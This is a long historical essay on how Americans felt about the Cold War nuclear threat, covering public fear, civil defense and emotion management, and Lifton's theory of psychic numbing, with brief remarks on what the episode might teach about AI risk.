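# Emotional responses to the nuclear threat in the Cold War, and what they can teach about AI risk

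## The nuclear danger and the rise and fall of public fear, 1945 to 1991

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For much of that time each country had enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of the other's population. Ordinary people knew this, but still went to work, raised children and paid mortgages. Psychiatrists, pollsters, officials and film-makers recorded how people felt about the threat, and often tried to change it. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies now warn that advanced AI could also kill enormous numbers of people, so people look to the Cold War for lessons about living with such a warning. Whether the comparison is any good depends partly on what the weapons could do at each date and who was worrying about them at the time.

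### How the danger grew

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. American scientists tested one in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and within a month the United States had dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The United States had no nuclear rival until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Vaynman and Williams (2005) put the American stock that year at 200 weapons. By 1953 both countries had developed the hydrogen bomb, which also uses the fusion of light nuclei and was, by the same account, roughly 1,000 times more powerful.

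Hydrogen bombs also did harm far from the target, because their explosions threw up radioactive dust, or fallout, that the wind carried. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how the American tests of 1954 scattered ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen eighty-five miles from the site.

Nuclear attacks also became faster. The bombers of 1945 took hours to reach a target, but the intercontinental missiles that both superpowers developed in the 1950s took about thirty minutes. A government that detected incoming missiles had to decide within that time whether to fire its own. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that two decades after the Cold War, about 1,800 American and Russian warheads were still on missiles that crews could launch 5 to 15 minutes after an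 order.

The number of nuclear warheads in the world grew for forty years. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Defense Department figures in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. The world total kept growing, which must have been mostly due to Soviet production, and peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986. Counting warheads understates the change in one respect, because by the 1970s a single American missile could carry up to sixteen of them, each with its own target.

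### Deterrence and arms control

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would make it not worthwhile. The political scientist Bernard Brodie set out the main idea in 1946, and Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, made it the public basis of nuclear strategy in the late 1960s. An all-out first strike might be worthwhile if it would destroy all the other side's weapons, but it could not be if enough would survive in silos and submarines to wreck the attacker's cities in return. McNamara called this "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor". When both sides can retaliate in this way, the situation is called mutually assured destruction.

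Oddly, deterrence makes a shield over one's own cities a provocation, because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate and so its confidence that nobody will attack. The threat must also be believable, so a government must seem ready to kill tens of millions of people when doing so could no longer save anyone. Boyer recounts that Catholic and Protestant writers found this intolerable, because their churches condemned the destruction of whole cities and the policy rested on a sincere readiness to destroy them. Other critics asked what would happen if a faulty machine or a confused officer set off a nuclear exchange by mistake. No nuclear war occurred, but a single run of history cannot show whether deterrence worked or the system was moderately risky and the world was lucky.

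Arms control means limiting weapons by agreement without abolishing them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned its signatories from testing nuclear weapons in the open air but allowed underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to keep the bomb from spreading to more countries. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defense systems each, in line with the logic of deterrence, and froze their missile launchers for five years at the number already built or under construction. Both countries could still put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals could grow while the agreements were in force.

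### Three waves of attention

Public attention to the nuclear danger rose in 1945 and 1946, again from the mid-1950s to 1963, and again from about 1979 to 1985, with long quiet stretches in between. These changes did not follow the size of the arsenals.

The bomb prompted more talk than terror in 1945 and 1946, as far as polls show. Scientists who had worked on it campaigned for international control of atomic energy. But 69 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1945 that developing the bomb was a good thing, and that share fell to 55 percent in 1947 before rising to 59 percent in 1949. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that two months after the war ended, 53 percent thought the country could find a way to protect itself from atomic bombs. The historian Spencer Weart dates the real escalation of fear to the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, not to Hiroshima, according to *The Rise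 of Nuclear Fear*, a review of his book in Physics Today.

From 1954, fallout from nuclear tests reached people at home. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, turned up in wheat and milk. The number of American magazine articles about nuclear weapons jumped in 1954 and stayed high, and a protest movement against testing formed. In 1959, Boyer notes, 64 percent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the country's most urgent problem. In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

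Public attention to the nuclear danger then largely disappeared. The Senate ratified the test ban in September 1963. The 64 percent recorded in 1959 had fallen to 16 percent by 1965, and in 1969, when Gallup asked people for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Part of this fall comes from a change of categories. The 1959 answer covered war of any kind, while the 1969 poll counted the Vietnam War separately, and 63 percent named it. But the fall is still very large, and magazine coverage also dropped steeply over the same years. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with bombs fifty times the size of the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Studio C Chicago's *Paul Boyer* describes a 1982 lecture in which Boyer called the period from 1963 to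 the late 1970s the "Big Sleep".

Historians disagree about why people stopped paying attention to the nuclear threat. Washington State University's *Nuke Pop* (2016), a survey of popular culture, argues that the reason was psychological, and that the Cuban missile crisis frightened most Americans so badly that they avoided the subject. Boyer's explanation is more historical. In his account, treaties and friendlier relations made war look less likely, and tests had moved underground, where they couldn't be filmed. Civilian nuclear power made the atom seem more benign. Specialists took over strategy and offered deterrence as a reassurance, and people who might have protested against nuclear weapons put their energy into opposing the Vietnam War instead.

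If the avoidance account is right, a good deal of dread should have survived beneath the silence, and there are hints that it did. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. But Boyer calls the evidence for buried fear fragmentary, and his own account fits the timing better. He also points out that fear of a weapon reasonably depends on how likely anyone is to use it as well as on how many there are. In the late 1960s the stockpiles were larger than in 1962 but the chance of their use was probably smaller, so someone who had relaxed in 1964 was not obviously making a mistake.

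The last wave of fear came when relations between the superpowers soured again. President Ronald Reagan increased military spending, and members of his administration spoke of nuclear war as survivable. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. A movement to freeze the arsenals spread across the country, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* estimates that five million people around the world joined anti-nuclear demonstrations in the fall of 1983. At the end of that year, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50 percent or more. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29 percent, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Nuclear war fiction peaked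 later than public fear, in 1987. Washington State University counts between 30 and 85 works a year in the 1980s, compared with 7 to 35 a year from 1946 to 1979.

None of these curves measures the danger. The sociologist David Meyer observes that an issue's visibility need not match its urgency, and the nuclear case supports him. In 1945, when only one country had the bomb and there were only a handful of them, people talked about little else for a while. Later, they were quiet while arsenals multiplied.

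### Beliefs, feelings and actions

The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that the waves of fear were not shared by the whole public. She distinguished between beliefs, feelings and actions. Beliefs are what people take to be true, such as how probable a war is and whether they would survive it. Feelings are their emotional reactions and, in her classification, their policy preferences. Actions are what they do, from signing a petition to stocking a shelter.

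Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had hardly changed in forty years. In the 1950s the average American put the odds of another world war at about even; in the early 1980s a sample in Chicago put the odds of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-half, and a sample in Pittsburgh at one-third. The 1981 poll's figure of three-quarters looks like an outlier beside these, or like the product of a differently worded question. The one big change was that about 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor in 1983, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. *The Politics of Failure* (1989), political scientist Thomas Graham's review of over 500 surveys, also found that opinion on arms control was fairly stable and awareness of nuclear weapons extremely high, while public attention came in short bursts. So the rise and fall was mainly in how much people thought about nuclear war. Even this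 conclusion needs some caution, because pollsters asked about the bomb most often when it was in the news, which leaves the least data for the quiet years.

Fiske's three parts did not match one another. The typical respondent thought nuclear war was a real possibility and expected to die if it happened, yet seldom worried about it. About 77 percent favored a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most people did nothing to bring one about. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, keep the same division and add knowledge, meaning what a person understands about the weapons. They also define feelings more narrowly, as worry and emotion, which seems cleaner because a person can favor a treaty calmly.

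People can also act on fear in nonpolitical ways, which a count of marchers would miss. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that the more a person feared nuclear war, the less likely that person was to be saving money. The surveys compared different people at one time, so they cannot show that fear reduced saving.

Three further terms help to explain why beliefs, feelings and actions come apart.

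Denial means refusing to accept a threat one has reason to believe in, or keeping it out of mind. A driver who hears the brakes grinding and turns up the radio is in denial. Denial differs from what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing. In a published conversation (Carroll and Lifton), he describes numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel." A numbed driver would agree that the brakes are failing but feel little about it.

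Salience is how present an issue is in a person's mind at a given time. Most people know that houses can burn down, but a fire on their street brings the danger to mind, and they check their smoke alarms that week. Fiske adds that salience pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Nuclear war seems to have been far more salient to both antinuclear activists and survivalists than to the average person, but the activists campaigned against nuclear weapons while the survivalists built shelters and stored food.

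Political efficacy is the belief that political action, one's own or a group's, can change an outcome. If two parents are equally worried about the traffic outside a school, the one who thinks the town council listens may be the only one who goes to its meeting. In the studies that Fiske reviewed, activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could survive one, while survivalists believed that people could survive a nuclear war but that citizens could not prevent it.

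Inaction is much harder to interpret once these terms are defined. Fiske describes a friend with cancer who has about a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis, does not think about it often, believes she cannot change the odds and carries on with her life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is denying reality. Fiske thought that most Americans were in a similar position with nuclear war, and that researchers who worried about it professionally were too quick to assume everyone else was suppressing the same worry. If people are right that nothing they do will matter, their calm is not irrational.

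Fiske held that nobody knew whether they were right, and that data could not settle it. Three years later, Graham treated the question as one that could be studied. Comparing polls with government decisions from 1945 to 1980, Graham concluded that opinions held by less than half the public rarely influenced arms control, while those held by 60 percent or more did so even against powerful bureaucratic opposition. Because this finding is about large majorities, a person could accept it and still decide against writing a letter to a senator.

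### When one episode is a precedent for another

One episode is a precedent for another only if, in both, the same chain of causes leads from the danger to what people feel and then to what they do. Two episodes can look alike without sharing that chain, and then they teach very little about each other.

Popular explanations for public apathy in the quiet years included the numbing Lifton described and the influence of arms manufacturers. Boyer thought each explanation was partly right, but pointed out that both factors had been present since the early 1950s, while public attention had swung from one extreme to the other. Constant factors cannot by themselves explain that change. A proposed cause of apathy should have been stronger when apathy was greater. If it fails this test for the nuclear threat, there is no point in applying it to a new case such as AI risk.

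A precedent also applies to a new case only if the conditions that made it work are present there. Before the test ban, parents worried about strontium-90 in milk. Governments then moved the tests underground, and worry about nuclear war faded along with worry about fallout, although the arsenals went on growing. This would have been a poor precedent for the early 1980s, even though the weapons and the two countries were the same and crowds were in the streets again. Neither superpower had tested a bomb in the open air since 1963. The alarm this time came from hostile speeches and military confrontation, and there was no contaminated milk for a treaty to clean up. Anyone who offers the test ban as a lesson for AI would have to say what corresponds to the contaminated milk, and whether removing it would reduce the danger or only the worry.

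## Civil defense and the official management of fear

During the 1950s the American government wanted its citizens to fear nuclear attack, but not too much. People who felt too little fear would not train, volunteer or store food, while those who felt too much might panic after an explosion or decide in peacetime that deterrence was not worth the risk. Officials tried to produce the right amount of fear through civil defense, the government's measures to help civilians survive an attack.

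The United States closed its wartime civil defense program in June 1945. Interest returned when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. *Fear of Fallout* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) recounts that John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, wrote to President Truman that neglecting civil defense invited "an atomic Pearl Harbor". Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration at the end of 1950.

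### How much fear to aim for

The best evidence about frightened civilians came from the bombed cities of the Second World War. The psychologist Irving Janis's *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951) drew on interviews and records from Britain, Germany and Japan. Heavy raids terrified people, especially those who had narrowly escaped death, but most recovered fairly soon and lasting breakdowns were uncommon. Even in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Janis found little sign of mass panic. He proposed "emotional inoculation" for Americans, which meant giving them a tolerable dose of frightening information in advance, along with something useful to do, so that a real attack would be less of a shock. None of his subjects had lived through an attack on dozens of cities at once, so applying his findings to all-out nuclear war required a large extrapolation.

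Project East River, a study that three government agencies commissioned in 1951, turned ideas of this kind into a national plan. It was finished in 1952, and according to Physics Today's *Project East River* (1953), the public could see about a third of the 1,000-page report. The philosopher Guy Oakes reconstructs the study's reasoning in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993). The Soviet Union would soon be able to attempt a knockout blow, and neither the public nor many officials grasped how bad that would be, but anyone who did was likely to feel that nothing could help. The planners' remedy was to break the problem into manageable parts, before, during and after the attack, and to give people a job in each. A person who had learned to put out fires or run a field kitchen could direct their fear into that work.

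The political scientist Andrew Grossman, quoted in *Population Control* (2006), summarizes the project as "Fear is good, panic is bad." His summary leaves out hopelessness, which keeps people from preparing at all and is the subject of the passages Oakes quotes from the report.

Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration under President Eisenhower, worried more about panic. In a 1953 article for the popular weekly Collier's, much of it reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?*, he wrote that "Like the A-bomb, panic is fissionable" and that mass panic might be the cheapest way to win a war. He imagined a rumor of safety drawing such a crowd to the tip of Manhattan that thousands would drown in the harbor. The article let readers test their nerves with tasks such as counting crosses in a circle while an alarm clock rang. Peterson also advised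 them to learn about enemy weapons, buy a battery radio and keep three days' food. The article was an odd way to calm people, because it also gave them a reason to fear each other.

### Films, drills and rehearsals

The Alert America campaign aimed to recruit 15 to 20 million civil defense volunteers. In 1952 its three truck convoys toured the country for nine months with models and films of an atomic attack. About 1.1 million people in some seventy cities saw the exhibits, which advertisements promised would show them how to "beat the bomb".

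*Duck and Cover* (1952), a short film for children, features a cartoon turtle named Bert who pulls into his shell at the first sign of danger. Live actors then demonstrate dropping to the ground or under a desk at the flash. Schools practiced the same movements in drills. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's *Interim Civil Defense Instructions for Schools and Colleges* (1951) had already made schools part of the national plan, and later federal guidance included draft letters to parents. Some of the children later remembered the drills as frightening.

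The government used television to reach adults. In March 1953 it exploded a bomb in the Nevada desert near furnished houses with dummy families inside, and broadcast the test to the nation. On the Media's *The Day After, Today* gives the site's nickname as "Doom Town". A house about two-thirds of a mile from the explosion collapsed, while another twice as far away was badly damaged but stayed standing. The lesson for viewers was that preparation and distance mattered.

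The most elaborate instrument was Operation Alert, a yearly rehearsal for nuclear war that began in 1954. In June 1955, planners assumed that 8.2 million Americans were dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Eisenhower and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites, while reporters worked from a press center in Richmond, Virginia, where the White House controlled what they learned. The week-long 1956 exercise simulated the explosion of 97 hydrogen bombs over 52 cities. In Canton, Ohio, staff emptied a five-floor hospital in forty-five minutes, with scouts playing the patients. In Wright City, Missouri, women's clubs served stew, coffee and "hot corn flakes" to imaginary refugees from St. Louis. In *Stages of Emergency*, the performance historian Tracy Davis (2007) treats exercises like these in the United States, Canada and Britain as a kind of theater.

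### Oakes's thesis

Oakes (1995) argues in *The Imaginary War* that the real purpose of civil defense was to give Americans the resolve to live with the Cold War, rather than to protect them from the bomb. He reasons that deterrence depends on a believable threat to retaliate, and that the threat is believable only if the country making it would accept the risk of being hit in return. Americans would accept that risk only if they thought they could survive it, so the government had to persuade them that they could, whether or not it was true.

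Oakes calls the method emotion management. In a passage that opens *The Feeling American*, a study of Cold War literature and film, he defines it as a strategy for the "mobilization, administration, and control of emotional life". The strategy depended on making nuclear war look familiar. His later review, *Mobilizing for World War III*, describes the "conventionalization argument", which held that an atomic attack would have much the same effects as the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, so the methods that had protected Londoners from German raids would protect Americans too.

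The best evidence for deception comes from Eisenhower's cabinet. Oakes quotes the minutes of a meeting on the last day of the 1955 exercise, at which the president said that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" and that the great problem would be how to mobilize "what is left of 165 million people". The following January, Eisenhower wrote in his diary about a report on a hypothetical war. He noted that even a month's warning would hardly reduce American losses, and described the survivors' task as "digging ourselves out of ashes". The government nevertheless kept holding public exercises with the same cheerful message.

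Oakes calls civil defense "a deception practiced on the American people". That seems fair for the years after 1955, but less so for the earlier ones. By his own account, senior officials still believed in the program in 1953 and 1954, and running the big rehearsal changed their minds. Before then, they were probably not deceiving the public knowingly.

Officials also disagreed about how much to tell people. In November 1956 the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development, a group of psychiatrists, social scientists and others advising the administration, sent Eisenhower a top-secret report. Its members thought the public was too calm. They estimated that an attack causing 50 million casualties might lead to "national disintegration", mainly because people did not expect anything so terrible. People tend to turn on their leaders when they suffer far worse than those leaders led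 them to expect, as many Germans turned on Hermann Goering after Allied bombers got through. The panel proposed nationwide discussion groups where people would hear information "both frightening and hopeful" and work out together what to do.

The National Security Council's *The Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development* (1957), a staff review of this idea, saw merit in it, stating that citizens should share full knowledge of the danger "so that they can influence policies". But the staff also feared apathy, hysteria, and the growth of either "preventive-war or peace-at-any-price sentiment". They could not see how the president would explain a sudden announcement that things were far worse than people had realized. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for August 1, Eisenhower said that trying to inform the public by "dramatic actions" would create hysteria,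 and that he favored a gradual approach. By then the plan had shrunk to private discussions among small elite groups.

This is emotion management in Oakes's sense, recorded by the officials who practiced it. They were willing to keep the public less informed to prevent feelings they didn't want it to have. Other officials in the same papers thought reassurance was dangerous and wanted to tell people more. They don't easily fit Oakes's account of a single official story.

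### Did people panic, believe or ignore it?

They did not panic. Frank Fremont-Smith, the doctor who chaired the 1956 panel, had once warned, in a newspaper item headed *Panic Pitch*, that only "the merest veil of self-restraint" separated Americans from acute panic. But after a briefing from disaster researchers, his panel expected panic and riots to be much less widespread after an attack than hoarding, absenteeism and selfishness. It noted that the British had overestimated such reactions before the German raids. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli had reached a similar conclusion in 1954 from interviews with disaster survivors. He argued that people flee in panic when they think they may be trapped and an escape route is closing, but that most of the time they look for their families and help whoever is nearby. No one can be sure that this would hold after a nuclear war, but Peterson's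 claim that panic would spread in a chain reaction had little evidence behind it.

Most people also did not believe the civil defense campaign. Peterson had told readers that every city was a potential battleground and that no area was safe, but in a 1954 survey by Stephen Withey of the University of Michigan, which Fiske reviews, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Withey told the panel much the same two years later. The panel also described another large group who accepted that the bombs might get through but thought nothing could be done. Neither belief gave people a reason to learn first aid.

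The panel attributed the confidence to "blind spots", saying that people believed in a perfect air defense because they wanted to. That would be denial, but the panel also mentioned official statements that particular missiles or interceptors would keep the bombers away, and people who believed those statements may simply have been misinformed.

Most people ignored the program. The panel cited surveys in which 62 percent of Americans were aware of civil defense, but it judged that probably no more than 3 percent were significantly involved. According to *One Nation Underground*, a history of the fallout shelter, the overwhelming majority had neither made preparations by 1960 nor thought about making any, partly because they considered preparing the government's job.

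A few people openly refused to take part in the drills. New York State made it an offense not to take shelter during one, and on June 15, 1955, more than two dozen pacifists sat down in City Hall Park in Manhattan and waited for the police. Dorothy Day, a founder of the Catholic Worker movement, was among them. She thought the drill trained people to accept nuclear war, and she went to jail for protesting again in later years. In 1960 young mothers brought their children and toys to the park, and about 500 people refused to take cover. About 2,000 refused in 1961, and the government never held another Operation Alert. The protesters were a tiny share of the city's nearly eight million people, but the drill only worked as a show of national resolve if everyone took part.

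Oakes's thesis therefore describes what officials intended better than what they achieved. Americans in the 1950s mostly accepted deterrence while paying little attention to the program that was supposed to make it acceptable. Later evidence counts even more strongly against the officials' theory that people would accept deterrence only if they expected to survive a nuclear war. By the 1980s most Americans no longer expected to survive one, yet Fiske found that their support for a freeze did not extend to one by the United States alone.

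### The shelter debate of 1961

Hydrogen bombs made fallout a new concern for civil defense. People far enough away to survive the blast would still have to avoid radioactive dust for about two weeks. Oakes describes "Retrospect", a government-sponsored television series. In one episode, the host interviewed a Kansas couple who had spent seven days in a home shelter with their eight children. Another episode featured a farmer who had built an underground barn for four cattle and two horses.

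In May 1961 President Kennedy called on television for a national shelter program. That summer, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, he spoke about nuclear war in still more alarming terms. Boyer describes the public's response as panicky. For some months Americans argued widely about shelters. The Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh wrote that a family could rightly use force to keep neighbors out of its shelter, and other clergy were appalled. Congress voted about $200 million, largely to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings.

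Very few families built their own shelters. A common estimate is about 200,000 by 1965, or fewer than one for every 250 households. Shelters were expensive, and many people rented and had no yard to dig up. The Berlin crisis also eased before most people had to decide. Public fear in 1961 mostly led to arguments, even though it probably came closer than at any other time to the level that government planners had wanted ten years earlier.

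### The failed revival of the 1980s

Civil defense came back under President Reagan, partly because some strategists thought a large Soviet program might make Soviet leaders believe they could survive a war, or even win one. In *American Civil Defense 1945–1984*, Wayne Blanchard, a federal civil defense planner, found the subject more controversial than at any time since the early 1960s. In 1982 the administration proposed a seven-year program costing about $4.2 billion. Under the plan, people would leave the cities for the countryside in a crisis, before any missiles arrived.

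T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said people could survive in a ditch covered with doors, plastic and dirt: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." Overpeck places the remark in a long tradition of describing nuclear war in household terms to make it sound manageable. Jones's remark had the opposite effect, and opponents of the arms race quoted it for years as proof that the administration took nuclear war too lightly. Some cities declined to draw up evacuation plans, Congress refused most of the money, and the government had dropped the scheme by the middle of the decade.

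The British government had a similar experience with *Protect and Survive*, a booklet it had planned to hand out if war seemed near but put on sale in 1980 because of press interest. It advised householders to lean doors against an inside wall, pile earth or sand on top and stay underneath for much of the two weeks after an attack. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, which became one of the best-known texts of the British disarmament movement. In 1982 the government called off a national civil defense exercise after many local councils refused to take part.

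Civil defense advice had changed less than the public's expectations. In 1954 most Americans thought the military would protect them from the worst, so shelter instructions sounded like a precaution. By the early 1980s most people did not expect to survive a nuclear war. When officials told them how to survive one, many seem to have concluded that the officials were planning to fight it. Survivalists, who were already storing food, were among the exceptions.

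### Would sheltering have saved lives?

The case for civil defense was better than the jokes about it suggest. The Defense Department's handbook *In Time of Emergency* conceded that an attack would kill a great many people, and claimed only that losses would be "much less" if people prepared. This was clearly true for some people at some distances from a blast.

Ducking and covering can prevent injuries in a nuclear attack. The light of a nuclear explosion arrives at once, but the blast wave takes more than ten seconds to travel three miles. Someone who uses that time to get under a desk is much less likely to be cut by flying glass than someone who goes to the window. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, many people went to look at the flash, and the blast then injured more than a thousand, mostly with broken glass.

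Shelter from fallout could help even more, because the radiation fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, it drops to a tenth of its strength each time the number of hours since the explosion grows sevenfold. A level of 1,000 units after one hour falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. The 1956 panel assumed that radiation might cause more than half of the 50 million casualties in an all-out attack, so good shelters could have saved millions of people.

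Bigger bombs weakened the case for civil defense, though fallout shelters in the countryside still made sense. The distance at which blast wrecks a house grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful does the same damage about ten times as far away. The house that survived the Nevada test was less than a mile and a half from the explosion. To survive a hydrogen bomb 1,000 times as powerful, it would have had to be about fourteen miles away, which is outside most cities. Strategists came to regard the old city-based civil defense as obsolete for this reason, according to the social science journal Limn.

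Oakes's objection is more sweeping. A survivor can wash off fallout in a hot shower only if the waterworks are running, the staff have come to work and somebody is paying them. He argues that civil defense is unnecessary if society still functions that well and impossible if it doesn't. This overlooks the possibility that society would still function in some places but not others. The panel supposed that an attack would destroy about 90 metropolitan centers and leave perhaps as many untouched by blast and heat. Some waterworks would then run and others would not, and a basement stocked with water would be worth having. Eisenhower's gloomy diary entry doesn't settle the question either, because he was judging the arrangements of 1956, when the country had hardly any shelters. His remarks to the cabinet are harder to answer. Shelters might have kept millions of people alive for the first two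 weeks, but he was asking how anyone would feed and govern them afterwards.

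## Hiroshima and the theory of psychic numbing

American planners in the 1950s mostly had to imagine the survivors of a nuclear attack. In April 1962 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who was in Japan to study young people, visited Hiroshima and decided to interview survivors of the atomic bombing. Their accounts led him to the idea of psychic numbing, which he later used to explain why Americans who had never been near a nuclear explosion seemed so calm about the threat of nuclear attack. There is good evidence that the survivors went numb, but it is much less clear that numbness explains the Americans' calm.

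### What the survivors described

Lifton stayed for six months and interviewed seventy-five survivors at length, taping most of the conversations. He wrote in Partisan Review (1970) that he had picked about half at random from an official list and the rest because they had long been active on issues connected with the bomb. The random selection matters because people who speak publicly about a catastrophe may differ from people who would rather not.

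His book about the interviews, *Death in Life*, came out in 1968. One man had been a thirteen-year-old shopkeeper's assistant when his house collapsed on him, and he could still hear his neighbors screaming. Another could still smell the corpses nearly twenty years later, according to Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023). In *The Wisdom of Survivors*, Lifton (2009) recalls a history professor who looked down from a hill and saw that the city no longer existed, and a physicist who saw only darkness and thought, "The world is ending." Scientific American's *Twins of the Apocalypse* reports that the rumor many survivors found most disturbing was that trees, grass and flowers would never grow in Hiroshima again.

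Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist at Hiroshima University, told Lifton that the disaster had no clear end for survivors, who knew they might still fall ill and die from radiation. Kubo had also noticed that they seemed fairly calm, even when they talked about bomb tests and the danger of war, but that certain reminders made them extremely anxious. According to the historian Zwigenberg's *Nuclear Minds* (2023), Lifton found the conversation unsatisfying, though it helped him decide to stay. Yet Kubo's observation was one of the best arguments for Lifton's later theory, because a calm answer to an interviewer can evidently hide a great deal of fear.

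Lifton thought that survivors got through the first days by abruptly ceasing to feel, which he called psychic closing-off. In a passage that the critic Alvarez (1970) quotes, Lifton explains that this works partly through denial: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." It also protects survivors from a sense of complete helplessness, because people who could do almost nothing for the dying could at least keep the horror from taking over by feeling nothing. Lifton compared this numbness to a temporary, symbolic death that prevents a permanent one. Some survivors began to feel and talk again, while others stayed numb for decades.

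People who were not in Hiroshima during the bombing could also close themselves off emotionally. Alexander Leighton, the psychiatrist who led an American survey team there in 1945, became angry and then numb. He described shutting "a nameless something" in a box inside another box while it pushed against the lid (quoted in Zwigenberg 2023, *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*). Lifton's first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within a few days the same horrors affected him less. He came to think he needed this distance to do the work.

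A hostile reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused Lifton of reducing the survivors to "a bunch of neurotics" and so belittling whatever they had learned. That seems unfair, at least to his later writing. He admired people like Ichiro Moritaki, a philosopher who lost the sight of one eye in the bombing and afterwards sat in protest in front of the city's memorial whenever a country tested a nuclear weapon. Lifton also helped to get post-traumatic stress disorder into American psychiatry's diagnostic manual in 1980, which gave survivors' suffering official recognition. But the reviewer's complaint is harder to dismiss when applied to ordinary citizens, because a psychiatrist who treats their attitudes as symptoms may stop asking whether they have reasons for them.

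### From survivors to everyone else

At first Lifton only asked how far people in general had become "historically prone" to the survivor's guilt and numbing (Lifton, 1970). He looked for "shared themes", patterns that recur across many individual interviews, and treated them as features of a whole group or period. He openly called part of this method speculative. It works well for survivors, who had all lived through the same event. To extend it to Americans, he needed evidence of the same themes in Americans, which interviews in Hiroshima could not provide.

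The step has some basis. Leighton and Lifton both went numb without having lived through the bombing, so direct experience of it can't be necessary. But Leighton had walked through the ruins, and Lifton had spent day after day listening to survivors. Both were horrified before they went numb. Most Americans had seen only some photographs and newsreels. If they felt little about nuclear war, perhaps they had never felt much about it, rather than having gone numb.

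By the early 1980s Lifton no longer treated the matter as a question. *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), his call to awareness in a psychiatric journal, discusses the lesson of Hiroshima and the illusions that he thought sustained preparations for nuclear war. He found hope in the growing movement against the weapons. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) lists these illusions: that a nuclear war could stay limited, that shelters and evacuation would save people, that everyone would behave stoically, and that some unseen hand would rebuild the cities.

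But illusions are false beliefs, and someone who thinks a shelter will save him doesn't need numbing to stay calm. Lifton wrote that most Americans were starting to lose these illusions before President Reagan proposed a missile shield. Polls support him, at least on survival. By then most people no longer expected to live through a nuclear war, so something other than false hope must have kept them calm.

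Lifton also blamed professionals, especially psychiatrists, for helping governments impose what he called "nuclear normality". His main example was the 1956 panel that advised Eisenhower on public feeling. He quotes its warning that stressing annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost". The panel did give this warning, but Lifton's reading is partial, because the panel also thought the public was too calm and wanted to tell people more.

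In his last years, Lifton gave officials a smaller part in causing psychic numbing. He told the interviewer in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that people would have gone numb even if nobody had tried to reduce their fear. In Carroll and Lifton's conversation, he said this was because the mind instinctively shies away from destruction on an unprecedented scale. In *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview recorded a year before he died, he still described numbing as an inability or disinclination to feel.

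He did not always keep to that definition. In the Columbia interview he also says that people took in the hydrogen bomb's power, suppressed the knowledge and ended up with it "outside of awareness", which is closer to denial. The difference matters for testing the theory, because surveys can fairly easily show whether people know about a danger. Americans in the early 1980s plainly did know, since they described nuclear war as total destruction when asked.

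### One chance in three

The best test of Lifton's theory on ordinary adults is Fiske's 1986 review, because of the gap it revealed between grim beliefs and the lack of worry or action. The gap looks largest when the beliefs are turned into a personal risk, which takes one multiplication:

chance of dying in a nuclear war = chance that one happens × chance of dying if it does

If the chance of nuclear war is one-third, as in the Pittsburgh estimate, and war means certain death, a person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is also about one-third. If a "poor" chance of survival means one in ten, the risk is 30 percent. The Chicago estimate of one-half, from the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983), raises the risk to nearly one in two. Fiske remarks that most people would be considerably upset by a cancer diagnosis with odds like these.

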